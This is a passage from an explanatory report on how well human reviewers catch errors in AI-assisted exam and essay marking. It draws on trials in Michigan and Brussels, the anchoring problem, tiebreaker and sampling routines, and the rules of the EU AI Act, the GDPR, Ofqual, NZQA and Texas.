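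The number of reversals also fell, from 4.7 per first draft on the first assignment to 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute this to clearer rubrics. For example, the team rewrote the instruction "perform a thorough welfare analysis" to state what the analysis had to explain. Different assistants used the tool on each assignment, so the fall can't be due to the same people coming to trust it. But less careful checking by the second group could explain part of the fall, and we can't tell from the number of reversals whether it did.

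All the assistants interviewed recognised that the AI could make mistakes, and several said that it tended to be too strict. They preferred this because they found it harder to notice when the AI wrongly accepted a student's work. One explained, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." The researchers suggest making such tools stricter when there is a choice between the two kinds of error. Some errors would then be easier to notice, but assistants would also have more harsh judgements to correct, and when marking was too harsh, the Greek teachers left much of the error uncorrected.

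The tool saved no marking time. Rubric scores rose by an average of 23 percentage points when students revised their essays after AI-assisted feedback, compared with 17 points after ordinary feedback. An LLM scored the revisions using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions, so students who followed the suggestions may have scored well partly for that reason. Students who received AI-assisted feedback did no better on a later test, which humans marked without knowing which feedback each student had received.

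### Reviewing handwritten mathematics tests in Brussels

The second team, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), worked on two mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Their paper, *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, describes six ten-minute tests that added at most one point to a final grade out of 20. The software scanned each sheet, removed the student's identity and sent the handwritten answer to GPT-5.1, which marked it five times. A person then reviewed every mark, with the five scores and the AI's reasons on the page.

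The researchers hoped that a wide spread among the five scores would reveal errors. They tried several measures of disagreement, but no threshold reliably separated harmless variation from real mistakes. This result is consistent with the unanimous errors that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found, and it led the Brussels team to keep a human check on every answer.

Six experienced graders each marked some answers with the AI's help and others without it, in varying order. AI help reduced marking time by about 23% on average. (The paper's introduction gives 16% without explaining the difference.) The 95% interval runs from 1% to 40%, so the saving could be negligible or substantial. In two of the twelve comparisons, the grader was slower with the AI. For 120 scripts that take ten minutes each, a 23% saving would cut marking time from 20 hours to a little over 15.

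Graders who saw the AI's marks mostly gave very similar ones, closer than graders working alone came to the AI's marks or to one another's. About 3% of the marks were much further from the AI's than two human graders' marks ever were from each other. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues see signs of anchoring in this pattern, which would fit graders who caught glaring mistakes but accepted the AI's mark in closer cases. The researchers conclude that human review contained the errors effectively, but they had no reference marks, so they could not count the errors that graders missed.

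The team probably made this harder by using the highest of the five scores as the provisional mark, which they did to protect students from under-marking. This makes the remaining errors more likely to be generous, and the Michigan assistants found generous errors the hardest to spot. The middle of the five scores generally agreed slightly better with the human marks.

### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

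Teachers who write down their own mark before seeing the AI's can't anchor on the AI's mark. The Michigan assistants said they did something similar, judging each rubric item before consulting the AI. But the tool displayed the AI's judgement from the start, so this depended on their self-discipline, and there was no way to confirm it from the tool's logs. Neither team compared staff who had to mark first with staff who saw the AI's mark immediately, so the routine is plausible, but these trials didn't test it.

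With this routine, the teacher still does all of the original marking, which takes 20 hours for the pile of 120 scripts, and then spends more time on the scripts where the two marks differ.

A teacher who has already committed to her own mark may also gain little from seeing the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people made yes-or-no judgements with AI advice, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and misleading headlines. None involved marking. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they stuck to it in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of the cases where the AI was right. They were therefore only 1.2 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice.

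Marking first may therefore stop a teacher from adopting the software's errors without helping her find her own. One remedy is to have someone else settle disagreements between her marks and the software's.

### Two independent marks and a tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues studied a routine in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers worked out what the routine would have produced by pairing up judgements that people had already made without AI, rather than running a live experiment.

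In all ten datasets, the routine was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right, in which the routine reached the right answer 10 points more often. When the AI was wrong, the routine reached the right answer 12 points less often. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. A school that adopted this routine might therefore catch fewer of the software's errors, even if more of its final marks were right.

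The break-even rule helps to show when the routine would pay. On a yes-or-no judgement, it overturns the AI only if both people disagree with it. If each person is right with probability *h*, and their mistakes are independent, then

likelihood ratio = *h*² ÷ (1 − *h*)²

Suppose two markers are each right 80% of the time, judge independently, and overturn the AI only when both disagree with it. They would overturn 64% of its wrong judgements and 4% of its right ones, a ratio of 16 to 1. This would correct more errors than it introduces if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but not if it is wrong 5% of the time.

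In practice, people's mistakes aren't independent, because some cases mislead nearly everyone. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 53% of the time. Clumsily worded answers could cause the same problem in marking.

Marks on a scale also need extra rules, because all three markers may give different marks. For example, the teacher might give an essay 66, the software 59 and the tiebreaker 62. An exam body might take the middle mark, and call in a tiebreaker only when the first two marks are more than a few marks apart. None of the ten datasets includes a test of such a rule.

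The physics exams give some idea of the workload. The official marks and GPT-5.5's were independent, and they differed on about 30% of question parts but by more than one point on only 7%. If a second examiner checked only the parts where the marks differed by more than one point, they would look at about one part in 14, or one in seven for experimental work. Pathak and colleagues recommend using AI this way, as a second reader under an examiner's control.

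An exam body that already pays two people to mark every script could save much of the second person's time, but a school where one teacher marks each script would save no time. For the pile of 120, the teacher would still need 20 hours, and a colleague would need another six if 30% of the scripts went to a tiebreak.

### Random samples and checks by group

Checking a random sample is the quickest way to look for errors in marks that nobody would otherwise review. If 10% of the marks in a large pile are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of containing none of them. If 5% are wrong, the chance is about 21%, so finding no errors in a sample of 30 is good evidence against a high error rate but not against a low one. Marking 30 scripts at ten minutes each takes five hours.

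The person who marks the sample shouldn't see the automated marks, because anchoring would make the software look more accurate than it is. For this reason, the Brussels team had teaching assistants mark a random subset without the AI's scores. The override rate from ordinary review isn't a reliable measure of the software's error rate. In the example at the start, Teacher B would override about 18% of the marks when only 10% were wrong. Texas planned to have humans re-mark a quarter of the answers its engine scored, a much larger check than most schools could manage.

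Under confidence routing, the sample should include plenty of unflagged scripts, since teachers already see the flagged ones. A bad result has to lead to action, such as tighter limits on what the software may mark alone or a full re-mark.

A sample also lets a school compare the software's errors across groups of students or levels of work. The school has to compare the difference between automated and human marks in each group, because automated marks alone may differ simply because one group did better work.

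A small sample can easily miss a difference in how the software treats two groups. If the difference between the software's mark and the teacher's typically varies by five marks from script to script, and the school has 15 scripts from each group, the average difference would have to be nearly four marks larger in one group than in the other to stand out from chance.

In the first round of the physics study, this kind of comparison showed that GPT-5.5 was generous overall in all four sets of total scores. Pathak and colleagues studied the disagreements, clarified the rubric for three questions, and told the AI to work page by page and state where it had found the evidence for each mark. In the second round, the share of question parts where the AI's mark differed from the official one by more than one point fell from 13% to 7%. In the quantum mechanics exam, the number of students whose course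 grade matched the official one rose from 26 to 34 out of 40.

The second round used the same scripts that had guided the changes, so some of the improvement may not carry over to a new exam. Still, correcting a rubric changes every mark that depends on it, rather than the single mark changed by an override. As a related shortcut, Lu and colleagues propose showing assistants how often people have overruled the AI on each rubric item, so that they can concentrate on the items where it performs poorly. They have not tested whether this helps, and it would direct attention away from items where assistants had missed the errors.

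### Planted errors

None of these routines measures how well a school's teachers check marks. An exam body could measure this by adding scripts with agreed reference marks to a teacher's pile and giving some of them wrong automated marks. The share of these errors she catches would be an estimate of her sensitivity. If the added scripts also include right marks, the exam body can estimate her specificity too, and see whether her review clears the break-even bar.

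This is also a proposal. Neither the Michigan nor the Brussels team planted errors among their staff's ordinary marking, though several of the experiments described earlier used deliberately wrong suggestions in a similar way.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how well one teacher spots errors. If she catches six out of ten, the true share she would catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Testing twenty teachers with ten planted errors each would give a useful estimate for the group. At about eight minutes per review, checking ten planted errors and ten correct marks would add more than two and a half hours to each teacher's work.

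The planted errors also have to resemble the software's real ones. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study were much better at catching invented numbers than broken rules, so a test full of obvious slips would make teachers look more vigilant than they are. Overly generous marks and misread rubrics would be a fairer test. The exam body would also have to remove the planted marks before any student saw a result.

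Planted errors might also keep teachers alert, although a run of early errors did not have this effect on the workers in Beck and colleagues' study. If planted errors do help, they probably have to appear throughout the pile.

### Training in typical failures

Training could focus on the mistakes a particular system tends to make. The Brussels team identified two in GPT-5.1's marking. The model followed the marking key too literally, so when a key gave points for factorising, it awarded them for any factorisation, even one irrelevant to the problem. It also looked for something that resembled the right answer and sometimes gave full marks to an incomplete solution. A teacher who knows this can check whether each credited step leads to the next one.

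The Michigan assistants had taken a one-semester course in giving feedback and met weekly to agree on standards. The Brussels graders practised on 15 answers before each timed task. Neither research team compared trained and untrained staff, so their results don't show what effect the preparation had. Goulas and colleagues' registered trial of training could provide better evidence.

Any such trial needs to include right marks as well as wrong ones, because teachers who have just learned a list of typical failures may start to see them in marks that are right. Suppose training raises Teacher A's sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.70 but lowers her specificity from 0.95 to 0.90. She now catches between one and two more of the 12 errors in the pile, but she also changes five more right marks. Her likelihood ratio falls from 11.4 to 7, and the number of wrong marks left after her review rises from 10.6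 to 14.4.

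## What explanations and human checks do laws and exam regulators require?

Most rules on automated marking require some human involvement, and a few give schools or students a right to information about how the software works. None of the rules below expressly requires anyone to measure how many wrong marks reviewers catch. The most detailed duties, in the EU's AI Act, don't apply until December 2027.

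| Rules | Position in December 2026 | What a person checking marks would see or do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Have training and the power to override; the school receives instructions covering accuracy and limits |
| EU data-protection law | In force | Have real influence over any mark with serious consequences, unless an exception applies |
| UK data-protection law | In force | Take a meaningful part in such marks, or step in when a student contests one |
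| Ofqual's rules for qualifications in England | In force | Judge the work herself, with or without AI help |
| New Zealand's national writing tests | Automated marking in use since May 2025 | Re-mark answers near the pass boundary |
| Texas state tests | Automated scoring in use since December 2023 | Re-mark a share of answers, and others on request |

### Which marking software the EU treats as high-risk

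The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at any level of education, which covers automated marking. Lawmakers justified this by saying that such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, and that badly designed ones can repeat old patterns of discrimination.

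Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system has to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a human has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
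- do preparatory work for an assessment

The Act's introductory notes illustrate the third with software that checks a teacher's grades after she has given them and flags any that don't fit her usual pattern. Software that tidies the wording of comments she has already written would probably qualify under the second.

A company whose software proposes marks might claim the fourth because the teacher makes the final decision, but that argument looks weak. The notes' examples of preparatory work include indexing files and translating documents, whereas a proposed mark shifts the teacher's final mark towards it. The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people, which might include one that builds a profile of each student's abilities.

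The provider, usually the developer, makes this assessment itself and must document it before selling the product. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on the classification. The law firm Paul, Weiss dates the draft to about the same time as the July 2026 changes to the Act.

Under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use its maker didn't intend can become the system's provider. A school that adopted ChatGPT as its essay marker might therefore have to write the instructions and design the oversight that a specialist company would otherwise supply, which few schools could do.

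The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same start date from the new Article 113, as does AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The Commission had asked for a delay largely because the technical standards that providers would follow weren't ready.

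The rules may not apply to some software until later. Article 111 exempts systems already on the market by the start date until their design changes significantly, although the 2024 text required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. Companies often replace the language model inside a marking product, so the exemption may depend on whether that counts as a significant change.

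### What the AI Act would give a teacher

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that let the school interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, and the known circumstances in which it goes wrong. Where appropriate, they must also describe how it performs for particular groups of people.

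Good instructions for an automated essay marker might report a QWK of 0.80 against two examiners, a tendency to bunch marks in the middle, and lower accuracy on essays by students still learning the language. This information could help a teacher more than highlighted words would, because she can't see such patterns in a single script. But the provider has to give the instructions to the school, and the teacher may never read them.

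Article 13 is weaker on explaining individual marks. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A product that displayed a mark of 59 with no reasons could probably comply if its instructions were good enough. If a product does display reasons, the article doesn't require the provider to test whether they reflect how the system produced the mark.

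Article 14 covers human oversight, and is unusual in naming automation bias. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
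- stop the system

In marking software, this might mean a mark the teacher can edit, a way to switch the suggestions off, and a notice that people tend to accept automated marks too readily. The notice may have little effect, since the Greek teachers were already sceptical of AI marking and still did not correct its harsh marks enough.

The Act requires a stronger check when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have required a second marker in the same way, at least for final exams, but they didn't.

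Article 9 comes closest to requiring a test of reviewers. Providers must test a high-risk system against measures set in advance to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements, which include effective human oversight. The Act doesn't explicitly require providers to give teachers some wrong marks and count how many they correct, though one could read Article 9 that way. A provider that tested only whether the override button worked might claim to have complied. The technical standards could settle which tests are required.

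Article 26 requires the school, as the "deployer", to follow the instructions for using the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The school must also tell students when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

The word "authority" could matter in practice, because a teaching assistant who needs a professor's permission to change a mark doesn't have it. The article sets no minimum time per script, but a teacher who has to approve 120 essays by Friday could reasonably argue that she lacks the necessary support.

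### When a student can ask how a mark came about

If a student fails a course after a teacher approves an automated system's proposed mark of 38, Article 86 of the AI Act would let the student ask the university for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and that the student considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so an ordinary homework mark wouldn't qualify.

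The university might reply that the software proposed 38, that a lecturer read the essay against the rubric and agreed, and that the essay lost most marks for weak evidence. The student would learn who did what, but not necessarily what led the software to 38. (Article 86 isn't in the chapter that contains the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so students probably can't rely on it before December 2027.)

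Data-protection law can give students a more revealing explanation, but in fewer cases. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that exam answers and examiners' comments are the candidate's personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers marking. When a solely automated decision significantly affects someone, that person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

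*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. A formula alone isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be.

This is close to a legal requirement for a faithful explanation, and the court's suggestion resembles the test of altering a script to see whether the mark changes. Oddly, a student can demand this kind of explanation if software alone decided the mark, but not if a teacher was meaningfully involved, even though the teacher may not know what determined the mark she approved.

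### When a teacher's approval counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an exception applies, people can usually still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The EU's data-protection authorities count decisions that affect access to education as significant, so a grade that decides a university place would probably qualify, but a weekly quiz wouldn't.

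An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. According to the authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In marking, that presumably means the student's essay and not just the software's summary of it. It would be hard to argue that a teacher who approved 30 essays in two minutes had reviewed them meaningfully.

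The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (2023), holding that a credit agency's automated score could itself be a decision if a lender drew strongly on it. If the same reasoning applied to schools, a proposed mark that teachers nearly always kept might count as an automated decision. But teachers might also keep most marks because the software is usually right, so to defend itself well, a school would need to know what its teachers do with wrong marks.

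Selective review is a problem because the GDPR applies to the decision about each student. If software marks 120 exam scripts and sends 30 doubtful ones to a teacher, no human has considered the other 90 marks, and the teacher's work on the 30 doesn't count as involvement in the rest. For exams with serious consequences, the school would need one of the GDPR's exceptions to cover those 90 students.

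The UK has relaxed its version of these rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant changes took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations can generally make significant decisions this way if they tell the people affected about the decision, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to sensitive information about matters such as health or religion, which an essay about the writer's own illness might contain. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

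All these data-protection rules concern a person's role in a decision, but none sets a standard for how well the person performs it. A conscientious teacher who reads every essay but misses 80% of the wrong marks would still count as meaningfully involved.

### England: AI can help, but can't be the sole marker

Exam boards in England have less freedom than UK data-protection law would allow. Ofqual, which regulates their qualifications, told them in September 2023 that they couldn't use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) said this was mainly because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and because bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make the results unfair. It described the restriction as a precautionary approach for a system that issues about 11 million certificates a year. Ofqual still allows computer-based marking that follows fixed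 rules set by human experts, because it doesn't class this as AI.

The rule applies to work that schools mark as well as to exams. The awarding body Gateway Qualifications, in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual's slides for exams officers (2026) extend the ban to every component of a qualification, including coursework.

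How much the person has to do is less clear. Since the definition includes people who review marking, a teacher who only checks proposed marks might count as an assessor. But in its January 2026 working paper on AI in marking, Ofqual writes in one place that AI can't be the "sole mechanism" for determining a mark, and in another that it can't be the "sole or primary marker". Software that proposes every mark for a teacher to approve is arguably the primary marker, though not the sole one. Ofqual calls the amount of human involvement needed "a key regulatory question" and leaves it open.

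Ofqual recognises the weaknesses of human checking. According to the working paper, "human performance at checking may not equal their performance on the original task", and marking in parallel with the software avoids anchoring. It also recommends that exam boards monitor people and AI for "their effectiveness in combination". This is only advice at present, but if Ofqual made it a condition of approval, exam boards would have to find out what their reviewers miss.

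Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026. Ofqual now puts more emphasis on productivity and growth, but a notice relayed in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* states that "our regulatory approach remains the same". (BATOD is an association for teachers of deaf children.)

The assessment industry wants to move faster. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, argues that oversight shouldn't be "a reason to avoid innovation", and that human markers get tired and drift from the standard too. It cites a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time and referred low-confidence answers to humans. This is encouraging evidence about the software, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors the humans caught.

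Awarding organisations seem unsure what would satisfy the regulator. In a survey described in FE News' *Digital Assessment*, over 60% of respondents said AI-assisted marking was among their priorities for the next three years. The help they most often wanted was clear regulatory guidance, which 79% chose. The survey's sponsors also want research into whether AI still saves time once organisations account for human review.

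### What English teachers may do with coursework

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards, lets teachers use AI to help mark coursework if a human has final oversight. The source for this is *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), a summary by the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala of a *Mail on Sunday* report from November. The innovation director of St Paul's, a London girls' school that bans AI marking, called the guidance absurd. He objected that teachers could use any chatbot without training and that no evidence showed mainstream chatbots were fit for marking.

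His second objection goes too far, since several of the studies described earlier tested mainstream models and some found fairly good agreement with human marks. His first objection is stronger, because a teacher who pastes coursework into a general chatbot has no accuracy figures for that qualification, and the requirement for final human oversight doesn't specify how to compensate.

Some awarding bodies go into more detail. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* sets requirements on accuracy, privacy, transparency and knowing one's learners, and makes assessors fully accountable for the marks they give. Accountability may encourage care, but it is limited as a safeguard because assessors can't be held to account for errors that nobody finds.

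The Department for Education's June 2025 guidance is more cautious than the JCQ's reported position. It advises teachers to use AI marking only for low-stakes work, such as quizzes and homework, and to check the results. The department's product safety standards for generative AI mainly cover matters such as harmful content, monitoring, security and privacy, so a product could meet them and still mark badly.

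The same St Paul's director complained that the education minister, Lucy Powell, had told Parliament she saw no place for AI in marking, even though the guidance permitted it. A teacher would be safest reading each piece of coursework, deciding the mark herself and recording her reasons. None of the English guidance described here specifies what explanation the software should show her, or requires her school to test whether she notices errors.

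### Could AI marking weaken universities' defence against appeals?

Universities in England and Wales have a legal reason to care whether an academic really decided a mark. Students can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents it from considering matters of academic judgement. The OIA therefore can't decide that an essay deserved 68 instead of 59.

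Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking could put this protection at risk. The OIA defines academic judgement as covering matters where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and a judgement doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. Dickinson infers that the protection applies only if an expert looked at the work and formed a view. The OIA can investigate whether anyone did so, because that is a question of fact.

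In an OIA case from July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over an AI-detection tool. If AI had officially proposed the mark, the marker would probably have had to explain how far she relied on it.

Dickinson takes from Ofqual's working paper the point that AI saves universities no time if an academic properly reviews every answer. But without that review, he argues, the judgement may no longer be the academic's own.

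The choice is probably less stark than this. Graders in the Brussels trial reviewed every mark and still seem to have saved some time, though perhaps partly by anchoring on the AI's marks. An academic can also form a real view with help, as examiners have long done when they discuss a script with a colleague. Dickinson's use of the Greek experiment is even weaker. He concludes that people defer to AI in the direction that hurts students, but the result for lenient marks was too imprecise to rule out similar deference there.

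Losing the argument over academic judgement might also do a university less harm than Dickinson's title implies. If the OIA found that no expert had formed a view, its natural remedy would be to have an expert mark the work rather than choose a mark itself. Marking a whole year group's work this way would be expensive and embarrassing, but academics would still decide the grades.

The best evidence that an academic formed her own view would be a mark she recorded before seeing the software's. But the university would then lose most of the time saving that made AI attractive. The workload makes this step tempting to skip. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (2026), Richard Copeland, a quality assurance manager at a business school, calculates that reading 50 essays of 1,500 words and writing 200 words of feedback on each adds up to 85,000 words, about the length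 of a novel.

### New Zealand checks answers near the pass boundary

New Zealand's exam authority, NZQA, uses software in a way that Ofqual's rules would not allow. In May 2025, according to an NZQA briefing, software marked more than 55,000 writing assessments, mostly by students aged about 14 or 15. Experienced human markers then checked the assessments closest to the boundary between pass and fail, which made up over a third of the total.

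NZQA used automated marking mainly to speed up results. It reports in *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* that this and other changes brought results forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks in 2025, which gives schools more time to help students before their next attempt. NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, told RNZ (2025) that if a human check marker disagreed with the software, the human's mark would prevail.

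Concentrating human checks near the pass mark makes sense when students either pass or fail, because a small error can change the result only there. It gives less protection against large errors. If the software gives a high mark to an essay that should fail, the essay may score too far above the pass mark for anyone to check it.

NZQA tried the software on about 35,000 responses before it went live. According to NZQA, machine and human results agreed about 80% of the time, compared with 87% for human check-marking of external exams and 75% for the moderation of marks given by schools. The software's rate falls between the two human rates, though those come from different assessments.

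NZQA makes a bolder claim for the combined process, saying it gives "an extremely high agreement rate, far higher than human-to-human" (School News, 2025). The high rate may partly result from how the process replaces marks. Suppose software and a human marker disagree on 20 results out of 100, and 16 of those 20 are among the 40 nearest the boundary. If the human re-marks those 40 and her result always stands, agreement with her automatically rises from 80% to 96%. A second human would still disagree with some of her decisions. To learn whether the final results were more accurate, NZQA would need reference marks that didn't come from the check markers.

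A teachers' union paper described in Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'* calls for a hybrid of human and AI marking and notes that the number of check markers has fallen from 100 to 34. If 34 people had to check the 20,000 scripts that Klinkum expected in 2025, each would have nearly 600, compared with 200 for a group of 100. But the smaller group may have fewer scripts to check, so the fall doesn't prove that the checks have become weaker.

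Chris Abercrombie, president of the Post Primary Teachers' Association, told Newstalk ZB that human oversight was essential and that students should know when AI marks their work. He also complained of mixed messages, because new official guidance discouraged teachers from using AI for internal assessments while NZQA phased it in for external ones. The education minister, Erica Stanford, had suggested that AI could mark all internal and external assessments by 2030.

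There is a reasonable case for treating NZQA and schools differently, since NZQA can run a trial on 35,000 responses and a school can't. That case doesn't support Stanford's suggestion, because a trial on one kind of writing test provides little evidence of how well software would mark a history essay or a science investigation.

### Texas lets schools challenge a score

US states set the rules for their own tests. Texas has humans re-mark some of the machine-scored answers, but class teachers don't approve the scores. After scoring, teachers can read their students' essays and persuade the district to request a rescore.
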